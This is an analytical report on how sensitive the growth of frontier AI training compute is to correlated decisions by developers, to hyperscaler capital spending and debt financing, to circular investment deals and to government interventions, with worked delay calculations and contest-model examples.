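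Even a modest slowdown would matter more than the loss of the leader itself. Suppose that OpenAI left, nobody took over its chips, and growth among the others fell from g to a lower rate g′. After T years on the old path, the delay would be

[ln r + T × (ln g − ln g′)] / ln g′.

With r = 1.1, if growth fell from 5x to 4x a year, the record would reach the level planned for year three about 7 months late. If growth fell to 3x a year, it would be about 18 months late, more than twice the delay from losing four of the five developers while the fifth continued at full speed. The delay from slower growth would also keep getting longer, unlike the delays in the table.

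## Whether rival firms decide independently

Two firms decide independently if knowing that one has cut its training budget doesn't help anyone predict what the other will do. AI developers' decisions could be linked because the firms respond to each other's spending, hold similar beliefs about what larger models will bring, or depend on the same suppliers. A shared belief pushes every firm in the same direction, but competition for customers or chips can lead one firm to expand because another has cut back.

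### Similar growth and similar budgets

The leading developers' largest models have grown at similar rates, but Epoch AI's estimates, which end in May 2024, are imprecise.

| Developer | Data from | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5× | 3–10 |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 5× | 4–6 |
| Meta | July 2015 | 7× | 5–10 |

These intervals leave room for large differences. Over three years, compute grows 27-fold at 3 times a year and 1,000-fold at 10 times a year. Equal averages also don't show that firms' growth speeds up and slows down together. Two firms can both average fivefold growth a year but have their fast and slow years at different times, and their combined compute then grows more steadily than either firm's.

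A better test is whether one firm speeds up after a rival's success. Google DeepMind released Gemini Ultra about a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Epoch AI checked whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration in Google's training compute trend and found no decisive evidence that it did. If ChatGPT made Google scale up faster, the effect was too small to show in so few models.

The clearest case of developers moving together on training compute is a slowdown. When cheaper post-training methods appeared, most developers held back on larger training runs at about the same time, and only xAI went ahead.

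For 2026, the best evidence is capital expenditure, the money that companies spend on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That was also 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The companies' forecasts for 2026 changed during the year as follows, in billions of dollars.

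| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies will thus spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2024, or about 1.7 times as much each year as the year before. These figures cover all capital expenditure, including Amazon's warehouses. Between January and July, all four raised their plans, Amazon, Google and Meta by 10 or 11 percent each. This is weak evidence of coordination. If each company independently had an even chance of raising its forecast, all four would raise it one time in sixteen, and during a boom each company's chance is much better than even. Some of the companies also serve the same customers. Anthropic rents from both Amazon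 and Google, so its growth alone can raise both companies' budgets.

The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine companies will together spend $957 billion in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent, but that part of the extra money will pay for more expensive equipment. Even if each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, a 60 percent larger budget buys only about 2.4 times as much. Training runs could then grow fivefold only if developers gave them a larger share of the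 chips.

### A contest for a few dominant positions

Companies may be raising their budgets together because each fears the others. Cloud companies' capital spending is partly defensive, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. The race to invest may also partly reflect a perception that only a few companies will end up dominating the market, according to *I. Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the annual economic report of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

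A BIS economist built a model of such a race. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *The AI investment race*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Firms compete for a few dominant positions, and the winners take most of the revenue. Investing more improves a firm's chances.
2. Each firm counts revenue that it takes from a rival as a gain, although the sector as a whole gains nothing from the transfer. Firms therefore invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.
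3. Investing early gives a head start, so firms commit their money before they know how much AI will earn.
4. If revenue disappoints, indebted firms have to sell specialized hardware at the same time. Prices collapse, and the losses grow with the amount of debt.
5. Firms also hold stakes in one another, so one firm's failure can damage others.

A textbook contest, much simpler than Rungcharoenkitkul's, makes the second step concrete. Suppose that five firms compete for revenue of 100, and each firm's share of the revenue equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and its four rivals together spend S, its profit is 100 × x/(x + S) − x. The spending that maximizes this profit, its best reply, is

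x = 10√S − S.

If the four rivals spend 1 each, S is 4 and the best reply is 16, which captures 80 percent of the revenue. The rivals then have reason to spend more too. The only equilibrium is for all five firms to spend 16. S is then 64 and the best reply is 80 − 64 = 16, so no firm can gain by changing its own spending. Together the firms spend 80 to compete for 100, and each gets 20 percent, the same share as if all five had spent 1.

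Competition also pressures firms to build sooner. A firm unsure what AI will earn would normally have good reason to wait before building, but in a race, waiting gives rivals a head start.

Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers from company accounts and disclosed deals, and estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level. The estimate rises to around three times where lower prices attract fewer additional purchases, probably because a firm that adds capacity then has to win more of its sales from rivals. A third of all investment is excess in the first case, and two thirds in the second. As a rough illustration of the second case, a third of the four hyperscalers' 2026 budgets is about $243 billion, close to what they spent in 2024.

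The model also implies that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that committing early makes a bust more likely. Only strong productivity gains from AI can sustain the boom. In the BIS report's version, the sector's total payoff minus investment costs falls as competition raises spending, and could become negative in adverse scenarios.

The network result matters most for the firms' independence, because it means that one firm's failure can bring down others. *The AI investment race* finds this especially likely when financial links are more concentrated. Such links are common. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.2 percent of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. In 16.1 percent of the deals between AI firms, the investor and the recipient were also supplier and customer. These deals made up 46.4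 percent of the total value of deals between AI firms, so on average they were about 4.5 times as large as the rest. If a developer fails, a supplier that has invested in it loses both a customer and its stake.

### How far to trust the contest model

The figure of 1.5 comes from a model and depends on firms competing for positions that only a few can hold. If several developers can make good profits side by side, a firm has less to gain by outspending the others. The short leads on Epoch AI's capability index suggest that a larger training run doesn't give a firm lasting dominance. But firms invest based on what they expect, and they may expect a later lead to last.

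Strong demand would also weaken the result. According to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul accepts that potential demand for AI is vast and could justify a substantial expansion, and applies the warning only to the extent that contest motives shape investment. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, which suggests that computing was scarce then. Overcapacity could still follow, because shortages can encourage over-investment. The BIS notes that firms try to secure future capacity through long contracts, which expose them further if demand falls short of expectations.

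The depth of the bust depends on debt and on how hard the hardware is to reuse. Companies that buy chips with their profits don't have to sell them in a hurry. However, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that these companies are financing a rising share of their AI investment with long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that a developer with more chips than it needs can lease them to a rival that is still growing, but in an industry-wide bust the most likely buyers would also be short of money.

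History gives the model some support. The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in a reversal of investment and a recession. But these booms are famous partly because they ended badly, so they provide little evidence of how often investment booms end that way.

Even if the model is right, firms can over-invest for years while training compute grows smoothly, because the rivalry that makes spending excessive also gives each firm a reason not to pause. But the model does give reason to expect that when a break in that growth comes, it will affect many firms at once.

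### Beliefs that every firm shares

Firms don't need to watch each other to change course together. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simple condition for AI investment to pay off:

AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital.

Suppose a company invests $200 billion, about as much as Google plans for 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and capital costs 10 percent a year, the investment has to earn $60 billion a year on top of running costs, with $40 billion covering depreciation and $20 billion covering the cost of capital. If the equipment lasts only three years, this rises to about $87 billion. Nobody yet knows how long the current chips will remain worth running, and all the large buyers are making similar guesses about similar machines. Evidence that these guesses were too high would raise costs for all of them at once, without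 any firm reacting to a rival.

The firms are making an even larger shared bet on revenue. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but wrote that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations. If several firms had poor results, investors and managers everywhere would doubt that larger models earn back their cost, whereas one firm's poor results could be its own fault.

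Growth in the largest training run paused in 2025 because better post-training led developers to use their chips differently, but they kept buying chips. A discovery about methods can therefore slow this growth even if firms remain as confident in AI as before. If the slowdown is temporary, firms already have the chips to catch up. Doubts about revenue would be more damaging, because firms would buy fewer of the chips that later runs depend on.

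### The same factories

All the leading developers ultimately depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Google's own chip designs protect it from a fault in Nvidia's, but not from a shortage of memory or packaging. If an earthquake or a war stopped production in Taiwan, every developer's growth would slow in the same year.

Smaller supply problems affect firms unevenly. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 budget by $5 billion in October because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". Meta raised the lower end of its range by the same amount that month, so the combined lower end stayed at $720 billion. There is no evidence that Meta got the capacity Microsoft was waiting for.

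One would expect such offsets when supply is the limit. Suppose five developers with equal computing capacity each want to quadruple it, but the factories can deliver only enough for the total to grow 2.5-fold. If the developers share the supply equally, each grows 2.5-fold. The table shows what happens if some hold their capacity flat instead.

| Developers that don't grow | Growth of each of the others | Growth of the total |
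|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| One | 2.9× | 2.5× |
| Two | 3.5× | 2.5× |
| Three | 4× | 2.2× |
| All five | – | none |

The total grows at the same rate until a third developer drops out, because the remaining developers take the chips that the first two would have used. The largest training run could grow faster, since each remaining developer has more capacity. The shortage also means that moderately lower targets wouldn't slow the total. If all five developers lowered their target from fourfold to threefold growth, they would still want more chips than the factories could supply, and the total would still grow 2.5-fold.

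In practice the offset is incomplete. Some of the chips that one developer gives up would go to users outside the five, which would steady the world's total compute but not the frontier's. The offset also takes time, because existing contracts tie particular chips to particular customers, though a developer can sublet them as SpaceXAI did. Factory capacity is fixed only in the short term. If demand weakened, manufacturers would delay their next expansion, so a loss of enthusiasm that had no effect at first would slow growth a year or two later.

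### One firm's doubts and everyone's doubts

The textbook contest gives a similar result for rivalry over customers. If one of its five firms leaves, each of the other four does best to raise its spending from 16 to 18.75, so total spending falls only 6 percent, from 80 to 75. If all five instead conclude that the market is worth 50 rather than 100, each halves its spending and the total falls by 50 percent.

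Rivals don't always make up for another firm's cut, however. Suppose only two firms are left, each spending 25. If one cuts its spending to 4, the other's best reply is to cut to 16, because it can now be far ahead while spending less. Rivalry therefore protects the trend best when several firms are close together, as the five leading developers were in total computing capacity at the end of 2025, and less if one of them pulls far ahead.

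With five firms of this size, one firm's hesitation therefore threatens the trend less than the Herfindahl index of 0.22 suggests, since that calculation assumes the others don't respond. Rivals have a motive to continue, and while chips are scarce they can use whatever the hesitant firm gives up. But if all five change their minds, both protections disappear, because no firm is left to expand and chips are no longer scarce. This corresponds to a correlation near 1 in Kim's formula, where five firms are hardly steadier than one. The small number of firms matters less for the trend than the beliefs and funding sources they share.

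Chinese developers are the most plausible exception, because they may rely less on the same investors. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that the Western build-out depends on investors' confidence, so disappointing demand would force companies to cut back just as competition intensified. It contrasts this with the patient, state-backed capital that helped Huawei expand in telecommunications. If the five leading developers stopped, Chinese ones might well continue, but from far behind. Even if DeepSeek increased its training compute fivefold a year from the level of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would need almost two and a half years to reach the level Grok 4 set in 2025.

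## What a loss of financing would do to the trend

People have predicted before that the money for larger training runs would run out. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, which is almost elevenfold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied within two months that nobody could pay for this much longer. His arithmetic had three inputs:

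1. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the cost of a computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. By his calculation, the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. The largest experiment so far, AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million.
3. A technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, about the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

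Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, so companies would reach their limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government would reach its limit in 5 to 6. Carey made a small error in the first step of the calculation. With the correct formula, the cost grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, so each limit arrives a few months sooner. Much cheaper hardware could add another three or four years.

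Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, priced the same trend at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP). At the end of 2021, a training run on the trend line would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. With costs doubling every 3.4 months, one run would cost more than the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest.

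The elevenfold growth ended long before anyone reached these limits. Carey's trend would have put the largest run at about 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2022. Grok 4, more than three years later, used about half of that and cost around $500 million, a fortieth of his limit for companies. Epoch AI dates the slowdown to mid-2019 at the latest. Lohn and Musser also noticed it, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date.

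They were right that no budget can outgrow the economy indefinitely. But Carey badly underestimated how much companies would spend on computing in total. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than his limit for the US government, although that money pays for far more than one experiment. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, had correctly objected in a footnote that the limit would fail if companies kept raising their total budgets, as Amazon and Google were then doing. Carey's limit for a single run remains untested.

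Lohn and Musser's forecast for the next step was much more accurate than that of the trend they were criticizing. They estimated that a GPT-4 a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 4×10²⁵ FLOP, and would cost about $200 million. Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4 is 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

At today's slower growth of 3.4 times a year, the cost of the largest run would rise from Grok 4's $500 million to Carey's $20 billion in mid-2028 and his $200 billion in mid-2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* started from a similar cost, $380 million in 2025, but assumed growth of only about 1.6 times a year. Its projected cost doesn't reach $233 billion until 2040, with a 90 percent interval of 2033 to 2062. The forecast date depends far more on the assumed growth rate than on the exact ceiling, which is a good reason to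 distrust any particular date.

### Who pays for compute now

In 2018, technology companies paid for large experiments out of their research budgets. Today's developers use money from customers, shareholders and lenders, and the mix varies widely among them.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its reported cloud spending in 2025. Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

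Customers now cover most of Anthropic's costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue exceeded compute spending by about $7 billion, but staff and other costs, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, led to an operating loss of $567 million. A year earlier, the company depended much more on investors. As of December 2025, it was projecting a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI.

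OpenAI still needed outside money in the spring of 2026. SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $2 billion a month, about half of its planned compute spending, and raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Around the same time, OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Investors can therefore become less willing to fund one developer while continuing to fund others. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, while OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026).

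### From cash flow to debt

The developers' suppliers also need outside money. Until recently, hyperscalers paid for data centers mostly out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. The rating agency S&P expects six of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, according to Jiemian News' *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Their capital expenditure, which S&P expects to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027, would exceed the cash their businesses bring in. S&P thinks 2028 could be the turning point, with free cash flow recovering by 2029.

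Borrowing fills much of the gap. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' 2025 bond issuance at over $100 billion. They had passed their 2025 total by the middle of 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank cites a Barclays projection that hyperscalers will finance $240 billion of their 2026 investment with investment-grade bonds. The six largest US banks together typically issue $150 to $170 billion of comparable debt a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, also raised almost $85 billion by issuing shares in the second quarter.

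Some of the debt doesn't appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. In the arrangement the BIS describes, a group of investors sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows money and builds or buys a data center. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and often guarantees part of the debt. The company uses the hyperscaler's rent to repay the lenders. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler owes rent for years, much as it would owe interest.

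Developers use such vehicles too, including one that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes its planned financing as $31 billion of senior notes, which are repaid first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found about $35 billion of debt in other companies' filings, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom ships these chips, so it is guaranteeing most of the debt that pays for its own product. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could lose sales and owe the lenders money at the same time.

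### Amazon and Anthropic

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Amazon's deals with Anthropic work as follows:

1. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.
2. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
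3. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity using Amazon's own Trainium chips. inter.capital lists this as the largest of the three compute commitments for which Anthropic had then disclosed terms.
4. Anthropic's payments raise Amazon's cloud revenue. If they also help Anthropic grow, Amazon's stake becomes more valuable.

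Amazon's notes are converting into non-voting preferred stock, and Anthropic's listing has given it a market price. It is unclear how much of the $20 billion Amazon has paid.

Even if Amazon invests all of the new $25 billion in Anthropic, that covers at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors. In a similar deal from November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, so the investors could cover up to half. The Bank of England is concerned that AI companies' revenue forecasts may depend on such circular deals continuing. For the compute trend, the greater danger is that if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both money on its investment and a large customer, and might then build less computing capacity for everyone.

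### One developer loses its funding

If investors stopped funding OpenAI and it couldn't pay its cloud bills, the cloud companies that own most of the chips it uses would look for new customers, even at lower prices.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a failed AI company's chips would find buyers. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute spending. The company said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company that pays extra for chips at short notice would probably take a failed rival's chips at a discount. Anthropic is already renting SpaceX's Colossus chips until May 2029, according to Forkast.

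If nobody took over OpenAI's chips, the delay formula based on total capacity would still give a setback of less than a month. But the failure could spread, because suppliers have planned for OpenAI's $50 billion and lenders might start to doubt other developers' contracts.

### Every budget halves once

If every developer's training budget dropped to half of what it had planned and then grew as fast as before, compute would stay at half of its old path. It would reach each level about 5 months late, the same delay as when a leader with a twofold lead disappears. The delay would not get longer, because compute would again grow fivefold a year. Budgets would still rise in the year of the cut, since they were due to grow 3.4-fold and half of the plan is 1.7 times the previous year's budget.

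If the budget fell to half of last year's, the largest training run would use about three quarters as much compute as the previous one, instead of five times as much. That would delay the trend by about 14 months.

### Every budget stays flat

If budgets stop growing altogether, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.49 times a year. The doubling time rises from 5 months to

ln 2 / ln 1.49 = 1.7 years.

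After three years, the largest run would have grown 3.3-fold instead of 125-fold. Reaching the level planned for year three would take 12 years. Epoch AI's work on training time used a slower improvement in price-performance, 1.35 times a year. At that rate, the compute used in the largest run would double every 2.3 years. Moving chips from other uses to training would speed up growth only for a while.

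A single deep cut in spending would harm the trend far less than a lasting refusal to spend more, even though the cut would seem more alarming in the news. Budgets could stay flat without any panic, simply because investors decided that current spending was enough.

The effect of a closed bond market would probably fall between these two cases. The $240 billion of borrowing in Barclays' projection equals about a third of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. The true share is somewhat lower because the projection also includes Oracle's borrowing. Losing a third of planned spending would delay the trend by about 3 months if compute grows fivefold a year. But the hyperscalers would then have to fund their spending from their own cash flow, and their budgets could grow only as fast as their profits.

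More expensive credit would be a smaller problem than losing access to credit. The Bank of England tested a scenario in which US shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay on their debt rises by 3.5 percentage points. That rise in interest would add $8.4 billion a year on $240 billion of bonds, little more than 1 percent of the four companies' capital expenditure. The fall in share prices might matter more if managers came to share investors' doubts.

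### Contracts, buildings and old chips

These effects would take time to appear. Anthropic's signed contracts are the clearest example, because its prospectus gives payment dates. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, another $377.7 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

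The first payment is about 1.75 times Anthropic's recent yearly rate of compute spending, and the second averages $116 billion a year, so Anthropic can't hold its budget flat without breaking or renegotiating contracts. If chip price-performance improves 1.49-fold, the payments due in the first year alone would buy about 2.6 times as much computing. That is well below the fourfold growth of its compute spending but far above the growth of price-performance.

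However, contracts delay a cut only while the developer can pay. A developer that has run out of money will default on its contracts, so they protect the trend much better when a developer hesitates than when it goes bankrupt. Contracts also make bankruptcy more likely, because the developer owes the same amount even if its revenue falls.

Construction already under way will also mostly continue through a bad year, because stopping halfway would waste what the owner has already spent. For example, TeraWulf, a data-center company, has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, which it will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Lenders can't easily withdraw from such projects, because most of the debt runs for more than five years.

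Data centers add no training compute until they have chips. The Bank of England notes that most of the debt so far has paid for buildings and facilities rather than chips. JPMorgan estimates that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. Chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings, so lenders who prefer long-term debt may be reluctant to pay for them. If credit tightened, companies could well finish their data centers and leave them partly empty.

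Existing chips are the most reliable cushion against a loss of financing. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so new chips supplied two thirds of the computing power at the end of the year. If companies spend the same amount on chips the next year, they add more computing power than they did in 2025, because chips have become cheaper. The table starts from a total of 1 and ignores the retirement of old chips.

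| Spending on new chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for the total to keep tripling | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Half of that amount every year | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Flat at last year's level | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With flat spending, the total still doubles in the first year, and its growth then falls gradually toward 1.49 times a year. After one year, nobody could tell from the total whether spending had dropped once and would grow again or had stopped growing for good. The difference becomes clear only in the second and third years. A flat rental budget slows growth immediately for developers that rent by the month.

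### From compute to capability

A slowdown in compute matters mostly for its effect on AI's abilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

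In their model, the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which also take compute. In the long run, A therefore grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, then

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

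with the same constant c throughout. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (Both are logarithmic rates. Half of fivefold growth in this sense is √5, or about 2.2-fold.)

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, so the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

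They then took OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterward. In this projection, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems have to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is 7 years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

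Flat budgets would slow compute growth more than OpenAI's forecast implies. The logarithmic growth rate of compute would fall to about a quarter of its previous value (0.40 / 1.61), so a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 28 months.

These delays are probably too long, at least for the earlier milestones. According to the Bank of England, by early 2026 METR had revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to around four months. That means progress had sped up by about 75 percent. There is no sign that compute growth sped up by nearly as much, so c may not be constant. The Bank also puts the time horizon of the latest models at 16 hours. If it doubles every four months, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in a little over a year, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins.

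The model also assumes that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems can do much of that work, algorithms could keep improving quickly on a fixed number of chips. But experiments would still need compute, so Whitfill and colleagues would still be at least partly right that a compute slowdown also slows algorithmic progress.

### Revenue and reserves

Revenue growth is the best reason to doubt that financing will fail soon. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Their compute spending is growing three- to fourfold a year, so if revenue keeps up this pace, customers can pay for a rising share of it. Carey wrote when large models earned almost nothing, as did Lohn and Musser.

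Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after 144 percent in the second. At that rate it would grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than its compute spending. But lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and the company warns in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". If revenue growth fell to twofold a year while compute spending kept quadrupling, outside investors would soon have to pay for most of the increase in spending.

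Reserves give firms time to adjust. Most of the hyperscalers have low debt and credit ratings of AA- or better, so they can probably keep borrowing when weaker companies can't. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale added roughly $79 billion. The total is more than three times what its contracts require it to pay over the following year.

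How long such reserves last depends on whether spending grows. Anthropic's reserves could cover its compute spending for more than five and a half years at the recent rate of $40 billion a year, with no revenue and ignoring its other costs. If that spending kept quadrupling every year, they would last about 19 months.

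## What a single government decision would do to the trend

The law can stop even a developer that has enough cash for years of growth. Governments can intervene when a developer releases a model, when someone sells AI chips, when a company needs electric power or a building permit, or during training itself. Only a rule about training changes training compute directly.

| Where the government acts | Effect on training compute | How soon |
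|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Lost revenue leaves less money for later runs | Months or years |
| Sale of chips | Developers can't expand but keep the chips they have | About three months, Epoch AI's assumed gap between a chip's sale and its use |
| Power and building permits | Companies can't open new data centers | Usually years |
| Training | Runs stop or shrink | At once |

A ban on large training runs would affect the trend sooner than a halt in chip supply, but the effect wouldn't last as long. If a government banned large runs for six months but let companies keep buying chips, a developer could start a run after the ban as large as the one it had planned for that date. The record for training compute would return to its old path once that run finished. If the government instead stopped the supply of chips for six months, training would continue, but every later run would come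 six months late unless the factories made up the lost output. The recovery after a training ban depends on companies still buying chips during it. They probably would if they expected the ban to end, since they could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

### One government for five developers

The five developers with the most computing power all belong to American companies. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California.) Counting firms therefore understates the risk that a single shock, such as a US government decision, would affect all five at once.

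In an example with invented numbers, five developers again each have an independent 10 percent chance of pausing in a given year, so the chance that all five pause is 1 in 100,000. Adding a government with a 1 percent chance of stopping them all raises the chance that everyone stops to about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher, and almost all of that comes from the government. If three of the developers were in one country and two in another, and each government had an independent 1 percent chance of stopping the developers in its country, the chance that all five stop would fall to about 1 in 4,600.

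Computing power is also concentrated by country. In Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer dataset, the United States hosted about 75 percent of total performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. The effective number of countries is about 1.7, compared with 4.5 for the five developers. American companies also trained 18 of the 25 largest models known at the time. The dataset is far from complete, but Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data and consider them reasonably reliable.

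If the United States stopped all its developers, the record would stand still until China caught up. The American systems in the dataset had about five times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, and almost eight times in H100-equivalents. If the leading developer in each country has the same share of national capacity, China's would need 12 to 15 months to catch up at fivefold annual growth. Comparing actual models gives a longer delay, since a developer starting from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute would need almost two and a half years to reach Grok 4's. Both estimates are far longer than the delay from losing only the largest developer, which would be less than a month based on total capacity.

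Moving a data center abroad gives only limited protection. France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have started investing in their own AI infrastructure, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could block their access to chips. Taiwan and South Korea have similar power over everyone else, because TSMC makes most advanced processors and two of the three memory makers are Korean. Having more governments involved doesn't reduce the effect of a single government's decision, since a training run needs products from all these countries and any one of them can interrupt the supply.

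### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic, a leading developer, to disable its best models, Mythos and Fable. A June 12 letter from the Commerce Department required a license before any export or transfer of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own employees. The department let Anthropic give access to selected partners in late June and lifted the controls on June 30, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Fable was available worldwide again on July 1.

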